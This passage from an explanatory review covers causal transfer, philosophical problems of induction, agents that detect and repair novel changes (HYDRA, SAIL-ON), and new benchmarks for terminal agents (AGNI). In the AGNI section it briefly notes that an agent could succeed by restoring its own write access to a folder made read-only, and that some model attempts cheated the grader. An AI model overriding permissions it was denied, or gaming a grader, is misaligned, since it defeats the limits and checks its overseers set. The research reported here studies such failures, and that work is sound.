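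The agent also has a numerical measure of abstract similarity. It starts with three basic patterns, a simple chain, a common cause and a common effect, and compares each with the possible structures of the new room. If turning a pattern $g^M$ into a candidate structure $g^A$ takes $D$ changes to the graph, the candidate gets a weight proportional to

$$e^{-D(g^A,\, g^M)}.$$

A candidate that is two changes away gets about 14% of the weight of a perfect match. Patterns that resemble the solutions in earlier rooms get more weight.

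This agent saw each room once and had 30 attempts, like the students. In the common-effect room, it did better after matching practice than after mismatched practice (p = 0.004). In the common-cause room, the difference was not significant (p = 0.44), although it was for the students. With structure learning switched off, the kind of practice made no significant difference in either room, which suggests that the stored structures produced the transfer.

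*Decomposing Human Causal Learning* (Edmonds, Qi and colleagues, 2019) made a related comparison, looking at each solution separately in rooms with three grey levers. The students and the model both found the first solution faster after the first room. The students also improved significantly at finding the second solution, but the model did not, and it needed more attempts overall.

The results show that storing structures can produce transfer that those reinforcement learners lacked. But the researchers supplied the three basic patterns, so by Chollet's standard they did part of the generalising themselves. The agent also permanently rules out a sequence if it has no effect once, which is safe only while the room's rules stay the same. The comparison is now mainly of historical interest, because the reinforcement learners started from scratch and built no model of the room, unlike agents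 that run on large pretrained models.

### Causal theories

An agent still has to fill in a stored pattern such as "common cause" with particular levers. *Causality in the human niche* describes a more general kind of knowledge, the *causal theory*, which is a model of causal models and can produce a new causal model for each situation.

For the balloon that falls on a porcupine, a simple theory might be that for any two objects $x$ and $y$, if $x$ is sharp, $y$ is inflated and $x$ presses on $y$, then $y$ bursts. We can apply this theory to a quill and a balloon to get a causal model with those two objects, or to a nail and a bicycle tyre to get another. The variables come from whatever objects are present, so nobody has to list them beforehand.

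Analogy can help to form such theories. According to Gentner's review, comparing two cases makes their common structure more noticeable, and people may then store it as an abstract schema. Someone who has formed a schema by comparing the needle and balloon with the nail and tyre can apply it to a porcupine without remembering either case.

The theory predicts well only if its conditions are right. A needle is sharp and a tractor tyre is inflated, but the needle doesn't burst the tyre. An object can also be usefully compared to more than one thing. The article's example is a colander, which is shaped like a bowl but lets water through like a net. Treating it as a bowl works for carrying apples but not soup.

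### Analogies in language models

Language models have learned from so much text that it is hard to find problems new to them. According to Gentner, Webb and colleagues reported in 2023 that GPT-3 did well on a set of analogy problems that people also solved. In 2024, Lewis and Mitchell compared GPT-3 and GPT-4 with people on similar problems that were not in the training data, and the models did substantially worse.

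A typical letter problem shows how to make such a test. If "abc" becomes "abd", then "ijk" should become "ijl", because the last letter moves one place along the alphabet. In an invented alphabet where "q" follows "k", the relation "next letter" still applies, but the answer is now "ijq", so a memorised answer fails.

The 2024 result weakens the case that those two models reasoned by analogy in general. Both models are several generations old, so the result does not show what current ones can do. Chollet's ARC puzzles have the same aim and use problems meant to be new to both the system and its developers.

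### Hume and Goodman on similarity

The lock-opening agent is built on the assumption that causal structures that were useful before may be useful again. David Hume argued in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748) that nobody can prove an assumption of this kind. Logic alone cannot prove it, because the idea that nature will change its course contains no contradiction. Experience cannot prove it either, because the argument that the future will resemble the past as it always has assumes the point in question.

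Hume observed that we expect similar effects from causes that look similar, but not always. Eggs look as alike as anything, yet nobody expects them all to taste the same. He thought that custom, not argument, leads us to expect similar effects.

Nelson Goodman showed in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) that accepting that the future will resemble the past is not enough to determine what to predict. He defined a thing as "grue" if it is green and first examined before some chosen future date, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. Predicting that emeralds first examined after that date will resemble the earlier ones could therefore mean predicting that they will be green, or that they will be grue and so blue.

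Goodman argued that "grue" can't be rejected just because its definition mentions a date, since whether a definition needs a date depends on which words one starts with. Let "bleen" mean blue if examined before the date and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as grue before the date and bleen after it.

*Seven Strictures on Similarity* (Goodman, 1972) argues that if every possible grouping of things counts as a property, any two of $n$ things share exactly $2^{n-2}$ properties. With a red lever, a blue lever and a door, each pair shares two properties. The levers both belong to the group of two levers and the group of all three things, while the red lever and the door both belong to the group of those two and the group of all three. By this count, a lever is as similar to the door as to the other lever. Some properties therefore have to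 matter more than others, and which ones do depends on the purpose. In Goodman's example of luggage at an airport, an onlooker may compare bags by shape and colour, a pilot by weight, and a passenger by destination and owner.

These difficulties matter more when causal relations change. People who study emeralds can safely ignore "grue" because emeralds don't turn blue. But in the electricity market with two seasons, the rule "price rises with temperature until day 180 and falls with it afterwards" has the same form as "grue", and it is true. An agent that rejects all such rules will be wrong at every change of season. If it takes them all seriously, it can't predict anything, because any pattern ends tomorrow under some such rule.

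### Three replies

#### Prefer relations that survived earlier changes

An agent can record how well each relation held when conditions changed. The model in *Decomposing Human Causal Learning* does this for the features of levers. The grey levers are in new positions in each room, so position should gradually stop influencing the model's choices, while colour remains a reliable sign.

Laplace's rule of succession turns such a record into a probability. If a relation has survived $s$ of $n$ changes, the rule gives a chance of $(s+1)/(n+2)$ that it will survive the next. In the experiment with students, the common-cause structure survived all five moves between the six practice rooms, so the rule gives it a 6/7 chance, or 86%, of surviving the move to the seventh. The seventh room had the other structure for half of the students who had practised on the common-cause structure.

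The rule assumes that the next change will be like the earlier ones, so it still faces Hume's problem. It doesn't solve Goodman's problem either, because the hypothesis "common cause in the first six rooms, common effect from the seventh" had survived the same five moves, and for those students it was correct. But an agent can use the record to distinguish relations that have already behaved differently, such as position and colour, and it often has to choose between such relations.

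#### Prefer simple descriptions

"All emeralds are green" seems simpler than "all emeralds are grue", but the second seems simpler to speakers whose basic terms are "grue" and "bleen". Measuring simplicity by the length of the shortest program doesn't remove this dependence on language. Switching to another programming language changes every length by at most a fixed amount, but that amount may be larger than the difference in length between two short hypotheses.

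An agent's sensors partly determine which language to use. A camera can detect green on its own, but detecting grue also requires the date. This is a practical reason to try "green" first, although it doesn't show that regularities in the world must follow the properties a camera can detect.

*Causality in the human niche* likewise treats a preference for simple explanations as a useful heuristic that can lead to false conclusions. In the electricity market, an agent that starts in summer will prefer the rule that price always rises with temperature, because it is the simplest rule that fits the data. That rule fails on the first day of winter. After a year of data, the two-season rule fits so much better that it justifies its extra length. An agent can therefore reasonably use simplicity to choose which hypothesis to try first, but simplicity is a poor predictor of how long that hypothesis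 will hold.

#### Rely on local facts

John Norton proposed in *A Material Theory of Induction* (2003) that facts about the particular subject justify an inductive inference, rather than any universal rule. If a few samples of bismuth melt at 271 °C, we can infer that all bismuth does, because samples of a chemical element generally share their physical properties. We can't make the same inference from a few samples of wax that melt at 91 °C, because "wax" covers many different mixtures. The two inferences have the same form, so the form can't be what justifies the first one.

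So neither colour nor causal role is always the right basis for matching levers. Colour is an excellent guide in a factory that paints every emergency stop red, but no such rule connects colour with function in the robot's two rooms. *Causality in the human niche* gives broader reasons why things share properties. Living things do so because of a common evolutionary history, and manufactured things because of a common technological history.

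Norton's view deals with Goodman's objection better than the other two replies do, because a local fact determines which similarities matter. It does not solve Hume's problem, since the agent must have learned the fact about elements or paint by earlier inductions, which relied on other facts. Norton regards tracing these supports as an ordinary part of science, but a critic can still ask what justifies the network as a whole.

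Local facts can also change. The factory may adopt a new colour code, but an agent that knows why it trusted the colour at least knows what to watch. A more serious limit is that an agent in a wholly unfamiliar place may have no local facts. Xu and Ren want their artificial world to be like this. Knowledge of vision in the actual world, for example, need not be true there. But they allow an agent to know in advance how such worlds are generated. It could know that the relations between small parts are stable, and would have to learn the rest after arriving.

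### When similarity misleads

Suppose an agent has practised in six common-cause rooms and then enters a common-effect room with four grey levers. It assigns a probability of 6/7 to the common-cause structure and 1/7 to the common-effect structure, the only two possible.

It pushes a grey lever at random, and the lever moves. In a common-cause room only one of the four levers can move at first, so the chance of this was 1/4. In a common-effect room three can move, so the chance was 3/4. The probability of the familiar structure falls to

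$$\frac{\frac{6}{7} \times \frac{1}{4}}{\frac{6}{7} \times \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{7} \times \frac{3}{4}} = \frac{2}{3}.$$

The agent pushes a second grey lever, which also moves, and then tries the door. If the door is still locked, the room can't have a common cause, because the second lever would then have unlocked the door.

An agent that recorded only whether the door opened would have learned nothing about the structure, because pushing two different grey levers at random and then the door fails three times out of four in either kind of room. To detect a misleading similarity, the agent has to carry over its predictions about the intermediate steps as well as the plan, and compare those predictions with what happens.

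Some mistakes are too dangerous for this method. Suppose a robot has put out campfires with water, and a pan of oil catches fire in a kitchen. The scenes are similar in more than appearance, since in both something is burning and water would take heat away from it. But in the kitchen, the water would sink below the oil, boil and throw burning oil into the air.

Before acting, the robot could ask what its earlier success depended on. The water had to stay on the fuel and cool it, and a robot that knows oil floats on water can work out that this won't happen in the pan. A robot that doesn't know this can look for an action that depends on fewer unfamiliar relations. Campfires go out when cut off from air, so it could put a lid on the pan. This is an analogy too, but if it is wrong, the lid will do much less harm than the water.

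## Noticing a change, finding its cause and recovering

An agent can fail in a situation it has never met, like the robot that pours water on burning oil, or in a familiar one that has changed without warning. Langley (2019), in *Open-World Learning for Radically Autonomous Agents*, gives the example of an unmanned underwater vehicle, built for shallow coastal water, that enters a new region. Unfamiliar kelp fouls its propellers, strong currents push it off course, and chemical reactions near a volcanic vent wear down its batteries.

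Holder and colleagues define open-world AI by sudden, unannounced changes like these. As Langley states the problem, the agent must find out from limited experience when the changes happened and what revised expertise would restore acceptable performance. Langley assumes that each change lasts long enough to be worth learning about. Only part of the environment changes, so relearning everything would waste the agent's limited time.

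Suppose the vehicle keeps veering to the right. It has to compare its actual course with the expected one (*detection*), decide whether the cause is a cross current or a misaligned propeller (*characterisation*), and then correct its model of the currents or of the propeller (*accommodation*).

### The SAIL-ON programme

The US defence research agency DARPA funded work on this problem from 2019 to 2023, in a programme called Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON). Holder and colleagues illustrate the programme's eight types of novelty with chess. Six teams built tests and hid the novelties in them from the ten teams that built agents. By the end, each agent had to handle all eight types in three domains and in a separate military one. The domains included Monopoly, Minecraft, Angry Birds and image recognition.

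Holder and colleagues list the programme's achievements as software that generates novelties, a formal classification of them, a way to measure how agents respond, and several kinds of agent that detect and adapt to change. More surprisingly, they also found that how well an agent performed after a change did not depend directly on how accurately it detected the change. Some agents did well because their methods didn't rely on whatever had changed, just as a driver who always keeps a long distance from the car ahead may be safe on an icy road without noticing the ice.

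They also report that characterising a novelty did not significantly help agents adapt to it. This is surprising, but a likely reason is that the programme asked agents to describe novelties using its own classification. The underwater vehicle can't work out which number in its propeller model is wrong just from knowing that a change is of type "environment". A diagnosis in terms of the agent's own model can be much more useful, as the heavier cart example below shows.

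### Comparing predictions with observations

An agent can detect a change by predicting what it will observe and checking whether its prediction error is larger than usual. It has to choose between frequent false alarms and slow detection.

Suppose a heating program predicts the indoor temperature every hour. Its errors are random and independent, with a standard deviation of 0.5 °C. A window then jams slightly open, and from that hour on the room is on average 1 °C colder than predicted. The program could use any of these rules:

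| The program raises an alarm when | Average time between false alarms | Average delay in detecting the window |
|---|---|---|
| One reading is at least 1 °C too low | 44 hours | 2 hours |
| One reading is at least 1.5 °C too low | 31 days | 6.3 hours |
| The average of a block of four readings is at least 0.75 °C too low | 123 days | 4.8 hours |

The delay in the last row assumes that the window jams at the start of a block. Averaging is better than the 1.5 °C rule in both respects, because random errors partly cancel. But if the window fell out and the room cooled by 5 °C, either single-reading rule would almost certainly raise an alarm at the next reading, while the averaging rule couldn't raise one until the end of the block. The best rule therefore depends on the size of the change, which the program doesn't know beforehand.

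Goel, Lymperopoulos and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Cognitive Architecture Framework for Handling Novelties in Open Worlds*, also had to choose between missing changes and raising false alarms when they built an agent for Polycraft, a version of Minecraft. One of the agent's detectors learned to reconstruct ordinary pictures from the game and flagged those it reconstructed badly. With a threshold that caught 95% of the episodes containing something new, the detector also flagged 69% of the ordinary ones. With a stricter threshold, it flagged only 19% of the ordinary episodes but caught only two thirds of the new ones. When an outside team tested the stricter threshold on novelties the developers hadn't seen, the detector flagged 30% of the ordinary episodes. A threshold tuned on known changes may therefore raise more false alarms than expected when the developers don't control the test.

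An agent that plans can check more than single readings. Mohan, Piotrowski and colleagues (2023), in *A Domain-Independent Agent Architecture for Adaptive Operation in Evolving Open Worlds*, present HYDRA, a framework for agents that plan with an explicit model of their environment. After carrying out a plan, a HYDRA agent simulates the same plan in its model and compares the two sequences of states. The inconsistency score is

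$$C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \gamma^i\, \lVert s_i - \hat{s}_i \rVert,$$

where $s_i$ is the observed state at step $i$, $\hat{s}_i$ is the predicted one, and $n$ is the length of the sequence. The discount $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight, because small errors build up over time even when nothing has changed. The designers set a threshold for each environment by hand.

HYDRA agents can also watch for unknown objects and unexpected rewards, and each monitor detects different changes. Mohan and colleagues tested the reward monitor in Science Birds, a research version of Angry Birds. They scored how well it separated changed levels from normal ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.91 when gravity stopped affecting the birds but only 0.53 when a storm blew them about.

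Missing a novelty does not always matter. The object monitor classified a new orange bird as a familiar red one, but the agent could still play the level. Goel and colleagues' agent mainly investigates novelties that stop it from completing its task, because there may be far too many others to explore.

### Searching for the smallest repair

Once an agent detects that its model is wrong, it has to find the error. Many different corrections may fit a few surprising observations, so HYDRA favors small ones. It changes a number in the model by a fixed amount, up or down, and simulates the old plan again with the changed model. It continues from the candidates that rank best on how well they match the observations and how few changes they contain. The search stops when the inconsistency score falls below the threshold.

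HYDRA also has a faster version, focused repair, which changes only one quantity at a time. Mohan and colleagues justify this by noting that two independent faults are much rarer than one. For example, if each of ten parts has a 1% chance of failing this month, the chance of exactly one failure is about 9%, and the chance of exactly two is about 0.4%. The argument doesn't hold if one failure causes another or several failures share a cause, as when a flood damages everything in a basement.

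Coltrane, another system from SAIL-ON, also looks for minimal changes to its model. According to Holder and colleagues, it writes these changes as small probabilistic programs and then searches for better ways to plan with the expanded model.

#### A cart that becomes ten times heavier

CartPole++ is a simulated task in which an agent balances a pole on a cart by pushing the cart in any of four directions. An episode lasts 200 steps of 0.02 seconds. In one experiment, Mohan and colleagues made the cart ten times heavier after seven episodes, without telling the agent.

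At first the HYDRA agent plans as before. Its pushes now accelerate the cart much less than the model predicts, so the observed positions and angles increasingly differ from the simulated ones. When the inconsistency score rises above the threshold of 0.009, the agent starts searching for a repair. The designers have listed the numbers it may change, including the lengths and masses of the parts, the strength of the pushes and gravity. In one recorded repair, the agent increased the cart's mass from 1 to 10, which was exactly right, and left the other numbers alone. This change lowered the inconsistency score to 0.0068. The agent then planned with the corrected model.

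The agent's reward fell to about 40% of the maximum after the change, then returned to nearly 100% in as few as six episodes. With a deep Q-network, a standard reinforcement learner based on a neural network, the reward fell to about 20% and took 300 episodes to reach 40%. Focused repair took 1.3 seconds on average to find a correction, compared with 19 seconds for the general search.

HYDRA had an advantage in this comparison because its designers had supplied an accurate model and put the cart's mass on the list of possible repairs, while the Q-network had neither. The experiment still shows how much an agent gains from knowledge that it can correct in one place.

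A repair that fits the observations may still have the wrong cause. Lowering the push force from 10 to 1 would also take nine steps in the search and reduce the predicted acceleration to about a tenth, much as a heavier cart does. The two repairs differ mainly in how far the swinging pole drags the cart, a small effect because the pole is light. Either repair might be good enough for balancing the pole, but if another cart ran into this one, the two models would predict very different collisions. Mohan and colleagues found that the first repair after a change was sometimes wrong and that later episodes corrected it.

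#### Results in three domains

HYDRA also ran in Science Birds and in PogoStick, a Polycraft task in which the agent gathers materials to build a pogo stick.

| Domain | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole++ | Cart ten times heavier | Reward fell to about 40% of the maximum and returned to nearly 100% in as few as six episodes |
| CartPole++ | Pushes twice as strong | Reward fell by 80–90% and recovered within a couple of episodes |
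| Science Birds | Stronger gravity | Performance recovered about 20 episodes after the change, with large differences between trials |
| PogoStick | Trees yield two to five times as many logs | The agent corrected its model after one episode, and its average score rose from about 10,000 to 15,000 |

The last change made the task easier. An agent that checked only for failures would have had no reason to look for a shorter plan, but HYDRA noticed the change because it got more logs than it had predicted.

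Repairing an agent's model isn't always necessary or sufficient. When Mohan and colleagues doubled gravity in CartPole++, the agent did almost as well as before and didn't attempt a repair. When they raised gravity to about eight times normal, no push was strong enough to control the pole, so a correct model would not have helped.

Sometimes the agent needs to change the order of its tasks instead. In one Science Birds level, hitting the lower of two pigs brought down a platform whose blocks shielded the upper pig. The agent normally shot at the lower pig first, so it stopped winning altogether. A version of HYDRA that moved a failed task to the end of its task list learned to shoot at the upper pig first. It then won only about half the time, because the upper pig was harder to hit.

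### Learning a new skill only for the broken part

Changing a number in the model helps only if the agent's existing actions can still achieve the goal. Goel and colleagues' agent can also learn a new way to carry out a step of its plan. Each step, called an operator, has conditions that must hold beforehand, effects that should follow, and a routine that carries it out.

Suppose the agent hits a tree and gets no logs. It could record in its model that hitting trees has no effect and look for another plan, or try again in case the failure was a fluke. If neither works, it looks for a missing condition. It knows that mining some other materials requires a tool, so it picks one up and tries again. It may also try other actions on the same tree, or the same action on a different kind of tree.

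If all this fails, the agent uses reinforcement learning to find a new routine for getting logs and leaves the other steps of the plan unchanged. It receives a reward when it has the logs and the planner can complete the rest of the task from there. Relearning only the broken step can save a lot of exploration. If a plan has ten steps and a random attempt gets each one right a fifth of the time, the whole plan succeeds about once in ten million attempts, but a single step succeeds once in five. *Learning to Bridge the Gap* (2024) also combines planning with reinforcement learning to recover from novelties efficiently.

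Adding the learner raised the share of completed tasks from 2% to 21%, from 0% to 59%, from 5% to 10% and from 0% to 21% in four scenarios designed to need it. In a broader test of 288 novelties, the share of tasks completed after a change rose only from 64.4% to 66.6%. This smaller difference could be chance, because Goel and colleagues ran each version of the agent through the test only once. The learner also started only after the other strategies had used up their time.

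The broader test also supports Holder and colleagues' point that detecting a change and coping with it are different abilities. When other characters in the game began to behave differently, the version without the learner correctly detected the change in only 61% of trials but completed 94% of its tasks, presumably because many of these changes didn't affect its plan. When the surroundings changed, for instance when wind began to push the player about, this version detected the change in 92% of trials but completed only 41% of its tasks.

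### When watching is not enough

In Goel and colleagues' game, a rival character normally competes with the agent for materials. In one variant, the rival behaved as usual but would also trade if the agent approached it. The detector that monitors other characters never detected this change, and a better threshold would not have helped, because nothing looked different until the agent tried to trade.

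*Diagnose, Recover, Certify* (Nguyen and Huynh, 2026) calls such a change *dormant*. For example, a warehouse robot that carries boxes at waist height may hardly use its shoulder joint. If the joint's motor weakens, the robot does its present work as before, but it may drop a box when someone later asks it to reach the top shelf.

Let $\pi_0$ be the robot's current policy. A change is dormant if the robot's observations follow the same distribution with and without it:

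$$\mathbb{P}^{\pi_0}_{\text{normal}} = \mathbb{P}^{\pi_0}_{\text{changed}}.$$

In that case, even a million more hours of carrying boxes at waist height would reveal nothing about the joint. The robot has to do something that uses the joint, which Nguyen and Huynh call a targeted intervention. DARLING, the method by Gerogiannis and colleagues that restarts after detecting a change, makes the agent probe occasionally, so that it can detect changes it would miss by following its current policy.

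#### Probing before the next task is known

Nguyen and Huynh's agent can run only a few probes, and it must run them before it knows its next task. It chooses them from a fixed set of movements, each designed to use a particular mechanism. For each probe, it already has predictions of how the mechanism would respond if it were healthy or had a standard fault.

To interpret a test, the agent takes the difference $\mathbf{h}$ between the two predictions and the difference $\mathbf{r}$ between the actual and the healthy response. It then calculates

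$$S = \frac{\langle \mathbf{r}, \mathbf{h} \rangle}{\lVert \mathbf{h} \rVert},$$

which is large if the actual response differs from the healthy one in the same direction as the standard fault. Suppose that, in a test of the shoulder joint, $\mathbf{h} = (3, 4)$ and $\mathbf{r} = (1.5, 2)$. Then $S = 12.5/5 = 2.5$. Dividing by the length of $\mathbf{h}$ again gives 0.5, so the response has moved half as far as it would with the standard fault. If the standard fault is a joint at 50% of its normal strength, this joint is probably at about 75%.

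The agent sorts $S$ into a few categories and uses the category to update the probability that each mechanism has changed. It uses the exact value of $S$ to update its estimate of how badly a mechanism has weakened, but only if the category favours a fault in that mechanism. Nguyen and Huynh prove that errors in the estimated severity cannot affect where the agent locates the fault, which tests it chooses in this stage, or when it stops.

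The agent uses the rest of its budget to reduce uncertainty about the severity, and then adjusts its policy. If the joint's strength $G$ is equally likely to be 50% or 100%, the best single correction is

$$c = \frac{E[G]}{E[G^2]} = \frac{0.75}{0.625} = 1.2,$$

so the agent sends the motor commands that are 20% stronger, up to its limit.

For each possible task, the agent also calculates a cautious estimate of its performance:

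$$L = \mu - \sigma\sqrt{\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the return the robot expects, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of that prediction, and $\alpha$ is the chance of error it will accept. If $\mu = 100$, $\sigma = 5$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, then $L = 85$. The robot would accept a task that requires a return of 80, but would use a safe fallback for one that requires 90.

If the agent's model is well calibrated, the return is guaranteed to be at least $L$ with a probability of at least $1 - \alpha$. The model assumes that at most one mechanism has changed, and only by losing strength. If the joint sometimes jams instead, the calculation may give a confident but incorrect answer.

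#### The price of a test

Tests take time away from useful work, so an agent has to decide how often to run them. Suppose the shoulder joint weakens about once a year and each test costs 2 euros in lost work. On any day there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a lift that a weakened joint would fail, dropping a load worth 1,000 euros. An undetected fault therefore costs about 1 euro a day. If the robot tests the joint every $k$ days, a fault goes undetected for about $k/2$ days on average, and the yearly cost is roughly

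$$\frac{2 \times 365}{k} + \frac{k}{2}.$$

Testing the joint about every 38 days is cheapest, at 38 euros a year, compared with about 108 euros for testing every week and about 95 for testing every six months. But to work out this interval, the robot first has to know that the joint needs testing, and then how often it weakens and how likely heavy lifts are.

A test can cause the harm it is meant to prevent. Lifting a heavy crate over a walkway to test the robot's shoulder could injure someone if the joint is weak, so the robot should lift a sandbag in an empty corner instead. Safe substitutes aren't always available. When a HYDRA agent sees an unknown object in Science Birds, it shoots a bird at the object to find out what the object does. In the level with the collapsing platform, the agent has only two birds for two pigs, so it would lose the level if an exploratory shot hit neither pig.

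### Models that an agent can repair

These systems recover quickly because their models have separate parts with known meanings. HYDRA can change the cart's mass in its model without changing gravity. A neural network that has learned to balance the pole usually has no single weight for the cart's mass, so there is no equally simple correction to search for. Language-model agents may have to find other ways to adapt. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026) addresses this problem for agents that work through a computer terminal.

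An explicit model also limits which repairs an agent can consider. HYDRA's designers choose which numbers in its model it may change and by how much at a time. The version that Mohan and colleagues tested could not add a new process to its model or a new condition to an action. If wind began to blow and the model did not include wind, the agent could only adjust something else, such as gravity or the speed of the birds, until its predictions matched what it observed well enough.

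Goel and colleagues' agent can add conditions and learn new routines, and it doesn't always need to know what went wrong. But it describes the world in a fixed language, which they call a hard limit on the novelties it can represent. They acknowledge that designers have to anticipate novelties to some extent to give the agent a useful starting set of categories.

HYDRA and Nguyen and Huynh's method also assume a single change that lasts. In HYDRA's tests, the change always came between episodes and stayed until the end of the trial. If the cart became heavier and its wheels then began to stick, focused repair could attribute the effects of both changes to one number. And if the environment changed again before the agent had finished its tests, the agent would combine evidence from before and after that change.

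A HYDRA-like repair could raise the expected delay on the commuter's road with the new level crossing, but it could not add trains to the model, because it searches only over the numbers already there.

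## Testing agents on problems nobody has seen

HYDRA recovered quickly from the heavier cart partly because its designers had included the cart's mass among the numbers it could correct. Its result therefore reflects their foresight as well as its own ability. Xu and Ren call a more general form of this problem the *trap of developers' experience*. Once developers have tested and debugged an agent on a problem, they can build the solution into the next version, so the agent's score then partly measures what the developers know.

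Suppose a robot fails a test in which it must open an unfamiliar jar. Its developers watch the recording, see that the lid turns only while something presses it down, and add a rule for such lids. The next version passes, but it is no better at opening a tin with a ring pull.

Keeping the problems secret permanently would avoid the trap, but Xu and Ren argue that a test will do little to advance research unless developers can study a failure afterwards. Choosing the problems more carefully doesn't help. They quote Wang's observation that early AI researchers chose theorem proving and game playing with care, yet the resulting techniques did not generalise well to other fields. Testers can keep inventing new problems, but they have to do so faster than developers solve them.

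### The Artificial Open World

Xu and Ren propose a program that generates whole worlds, which should meet four criteria. *Independence* means that what developers know about the actual world need not hold in the artificial one. *Similarity* means that the process generating the artificial worlds resembles the one that produced ours, so the actual world is like one of its possible results. *Openness* means that causal relations change and new problems keep appearing. *Asymmetry* means that generating a world is easy but working out its parameters from the result is hard or impossible, much as multiplying two large prime numbers is easy but recovering them from the product is hard. Without asymmetry, developers could write a program that simply works out each world's parameters.

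The generator builds the layered world described earlier, in which only the relations among the smallest entities stay fixed. It may randomize the form of the equations between entities as well as their coefficients. Finally, it adds the agent by making some entities its body. The agent can move this body, and affects the rest of the world only through what the body does to other entities. In one version nothing can destroy the body, and in another the agent has to keep it intact.

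A problem is a pair of states $(s_t, s'_t)$, where $s_t$ is the present arrangement of the entities and $s'_t$ is the target. For example, a clump of entities may be to the left of the agent's body in $s_t$ and to the right in $s'_t$. The agent solves the problem by finding a series of actions that turns the first state into the second. Countless arrangements can serve as targets, so the problems never run out. Developers may inspect all the data after a test, because what they learn about one world need not apply to the next.

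#### Three measures on one curve

An agent scores higher on a problem if it uses fewer observations and less time. Xu and Ren then look at how fast the agent earns points. Here is an invented record of the points two agents earn per hour in a world whose causal relations change after hour 5.

| Hour | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 2 | 6 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 6 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
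| Agent B | 1 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 10 | 2 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 10 |

An agent's speed of adaptation is how steeply its curve rises. A reaches three quarters of its best rate in hour 2 and B in hour 4, so A adapts faster. A reaches a level of 8 and B reaches 10. After the change, A's rate falls by a quarter and B's by four fifths, so A generalises better.

Xu and Ren want to merge the three measures into one value for intelligence but don't specify how. The choice matters because which agent is better depends on how often the world changes. If the world changed every five hours and both agents always responded as in hours 6 to 10, A would earn 38 points between changes and B 33. If it changed every 50 hours, A would earn 398 and B 483.

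The drop may also have occurred because the new regime is harder. A tester could check this by starting a new copy of each agent, with no experience, at hour 6. If the new copy of B also earned 2 points in its first hour, B's experience would have been of no use.

#### What the design leaves open

Xu and Ren planned to release the world as software that others could install, but the 2022 paper contains only a conceptual design, with no implementation or results. They did not settle how to compare the memory and computation of agents that run on different hardware, or how to allow for the difficulty of a target. Some targets come about without any effort, such as when two clumps would have drifted together anyway. They suggest that playing Go and recognising images should be special cases of their problems, but acknowledge that this needs further justification.

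A more basic difficulty is that independence and similarity conflict. Developers could build in what they already know if the artificial world were too much like ours, but if it were too different, a high score would be little evidence of how well an agent would do here. Xu and Ren propose that only the generating process should be similar, while the particular causal relations may be quite different.

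This works only if the generator resembles our world in the right ways. If it always used one family of differential equations, developers could build an agent that only fits the coefficients of such equations. That agent might do well in every artificial world, but it could not work out why a bank has locked a customer's card. Xu and Ren allow developers to build in knowledge of the generating process because they expect an agent with that knowledge to still adapt to the actual world, and this one would not. Varying the form of the equations makes it harder to build such an agent, but someone still has to choose the range of forms.

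A test can also have too much asymmetry. The agent has to learn some of the causal relations from its sensor data, so a world that nobody could decipher would be useless as a test.

### AGNI: breaking an assumption behind a success

Testers can also start from familiar tasks and change something that agents take for granted. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (September 2026) does this with language-model agents that type commands into a terminal. Its pipeline is called AGNI, for "assumption-guided novelty injection".

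A task consists of an instruction $I$, a software environment $E$ and a grader $G$ that checks the result. An agent may succeed only because of conditions that the instruction never mentions. For example, it may save a file to a folder, assuming it has permission to write there. AGNI makes the folder read-only without telling the agent, and keeps the instruction and the grader the same. The agent could still succeed by restoring its own write access.

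The researchers looked for such assumptions by having OpenAI's GPT-5.5 attempt each task eight times. They kept the tasks it solved at least once. A second copy of the model read the records of these attempts and listed what the attempts had relied on. A third copy proposed changes to what the agent observes, how it can act, what it is allowed to do or how the environment responds. It then built the changed environment and wrote a new reference solution.

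A changed task was kept only if its new reference solution worked and the original one failed, which showed that the task was still solvable but the old approach was not enough. GPT-5.5 also had to solve the task at least once in eight attempts. The pipeline then checked that the successful attempts had encountered the change and adapted to it, and rejected tasks in which the model had cheated the grader.

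#### Adaptation gap and disclosure gain

The study compares an agent's success rates on the original task, the changed task, and the changed task with an instruction that states what has changed but not what to do about it. The *adaptation gap* and *disclosure gain* are

$$\Delta_{\text{adapt}} = P_{\text{base}} - P_{\text{novel}}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{disc}} = P_{\text{disc}} - P_{\text{novel}}.$$

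Suppose an agent succeeds in 90% of attempts at the original tasks and 60% at the changed ones, but 81% at the changed ones when it is told about the change. Telling the agent about the change then recovers 21 of the 30 points lost, or 70%.

The researchers tested seven models on three sets of tasks, with five attempts per task. The table shows the percentage of successful attempts before and after the changes.

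| Model | Endless Terminals (140 pairs) | TB-Lite (118 pairs) | Terminal-Bench 2 (87 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0 → 74.5 | 93.2 → 71.7 | 88.8 → 79.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5 → 61.9 | 65.0 → 39.5 | 75.9 → 46.6 |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7 → 74.7 | 83.6 → 58.3 | 73.8 → 61.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4 → 74.2 | 70.2 → 49.3 | 66.0 → 54.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6 → 29.4 | 52.7 → 17.6 | 28.0 → 13.3 |
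| Grok-4.20 | 71.9 → 35.5 | 48.3 → 16.6 | 40.0 → 16.6 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5 → 23.6 | 32.4 → 10.3 | 21.1 → 6.9 |
| Average gap | 30.7 points | 26.0 points | 16.5 points |

Every model did worse on the changed tasks in every set, but its success on the original tasks did not reliably predict how much worse. On Endless Terminals, GPT-5.4-mini scored slightly higher than Kimi-2.6 on the original tasks but 13 points lower on the changed ones.

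The gap in points can mislead, because a model that seldom succeeds has few points to lose. On Terminal-Bench 2, the hardest set, the gaps for GPT-5.5 and Mistral-Large-3 differ by only about five points, but GPT-5.5 lost a tenth of its successes while Mistral-Large-3 lost two thirds.

#### Where the agents failed

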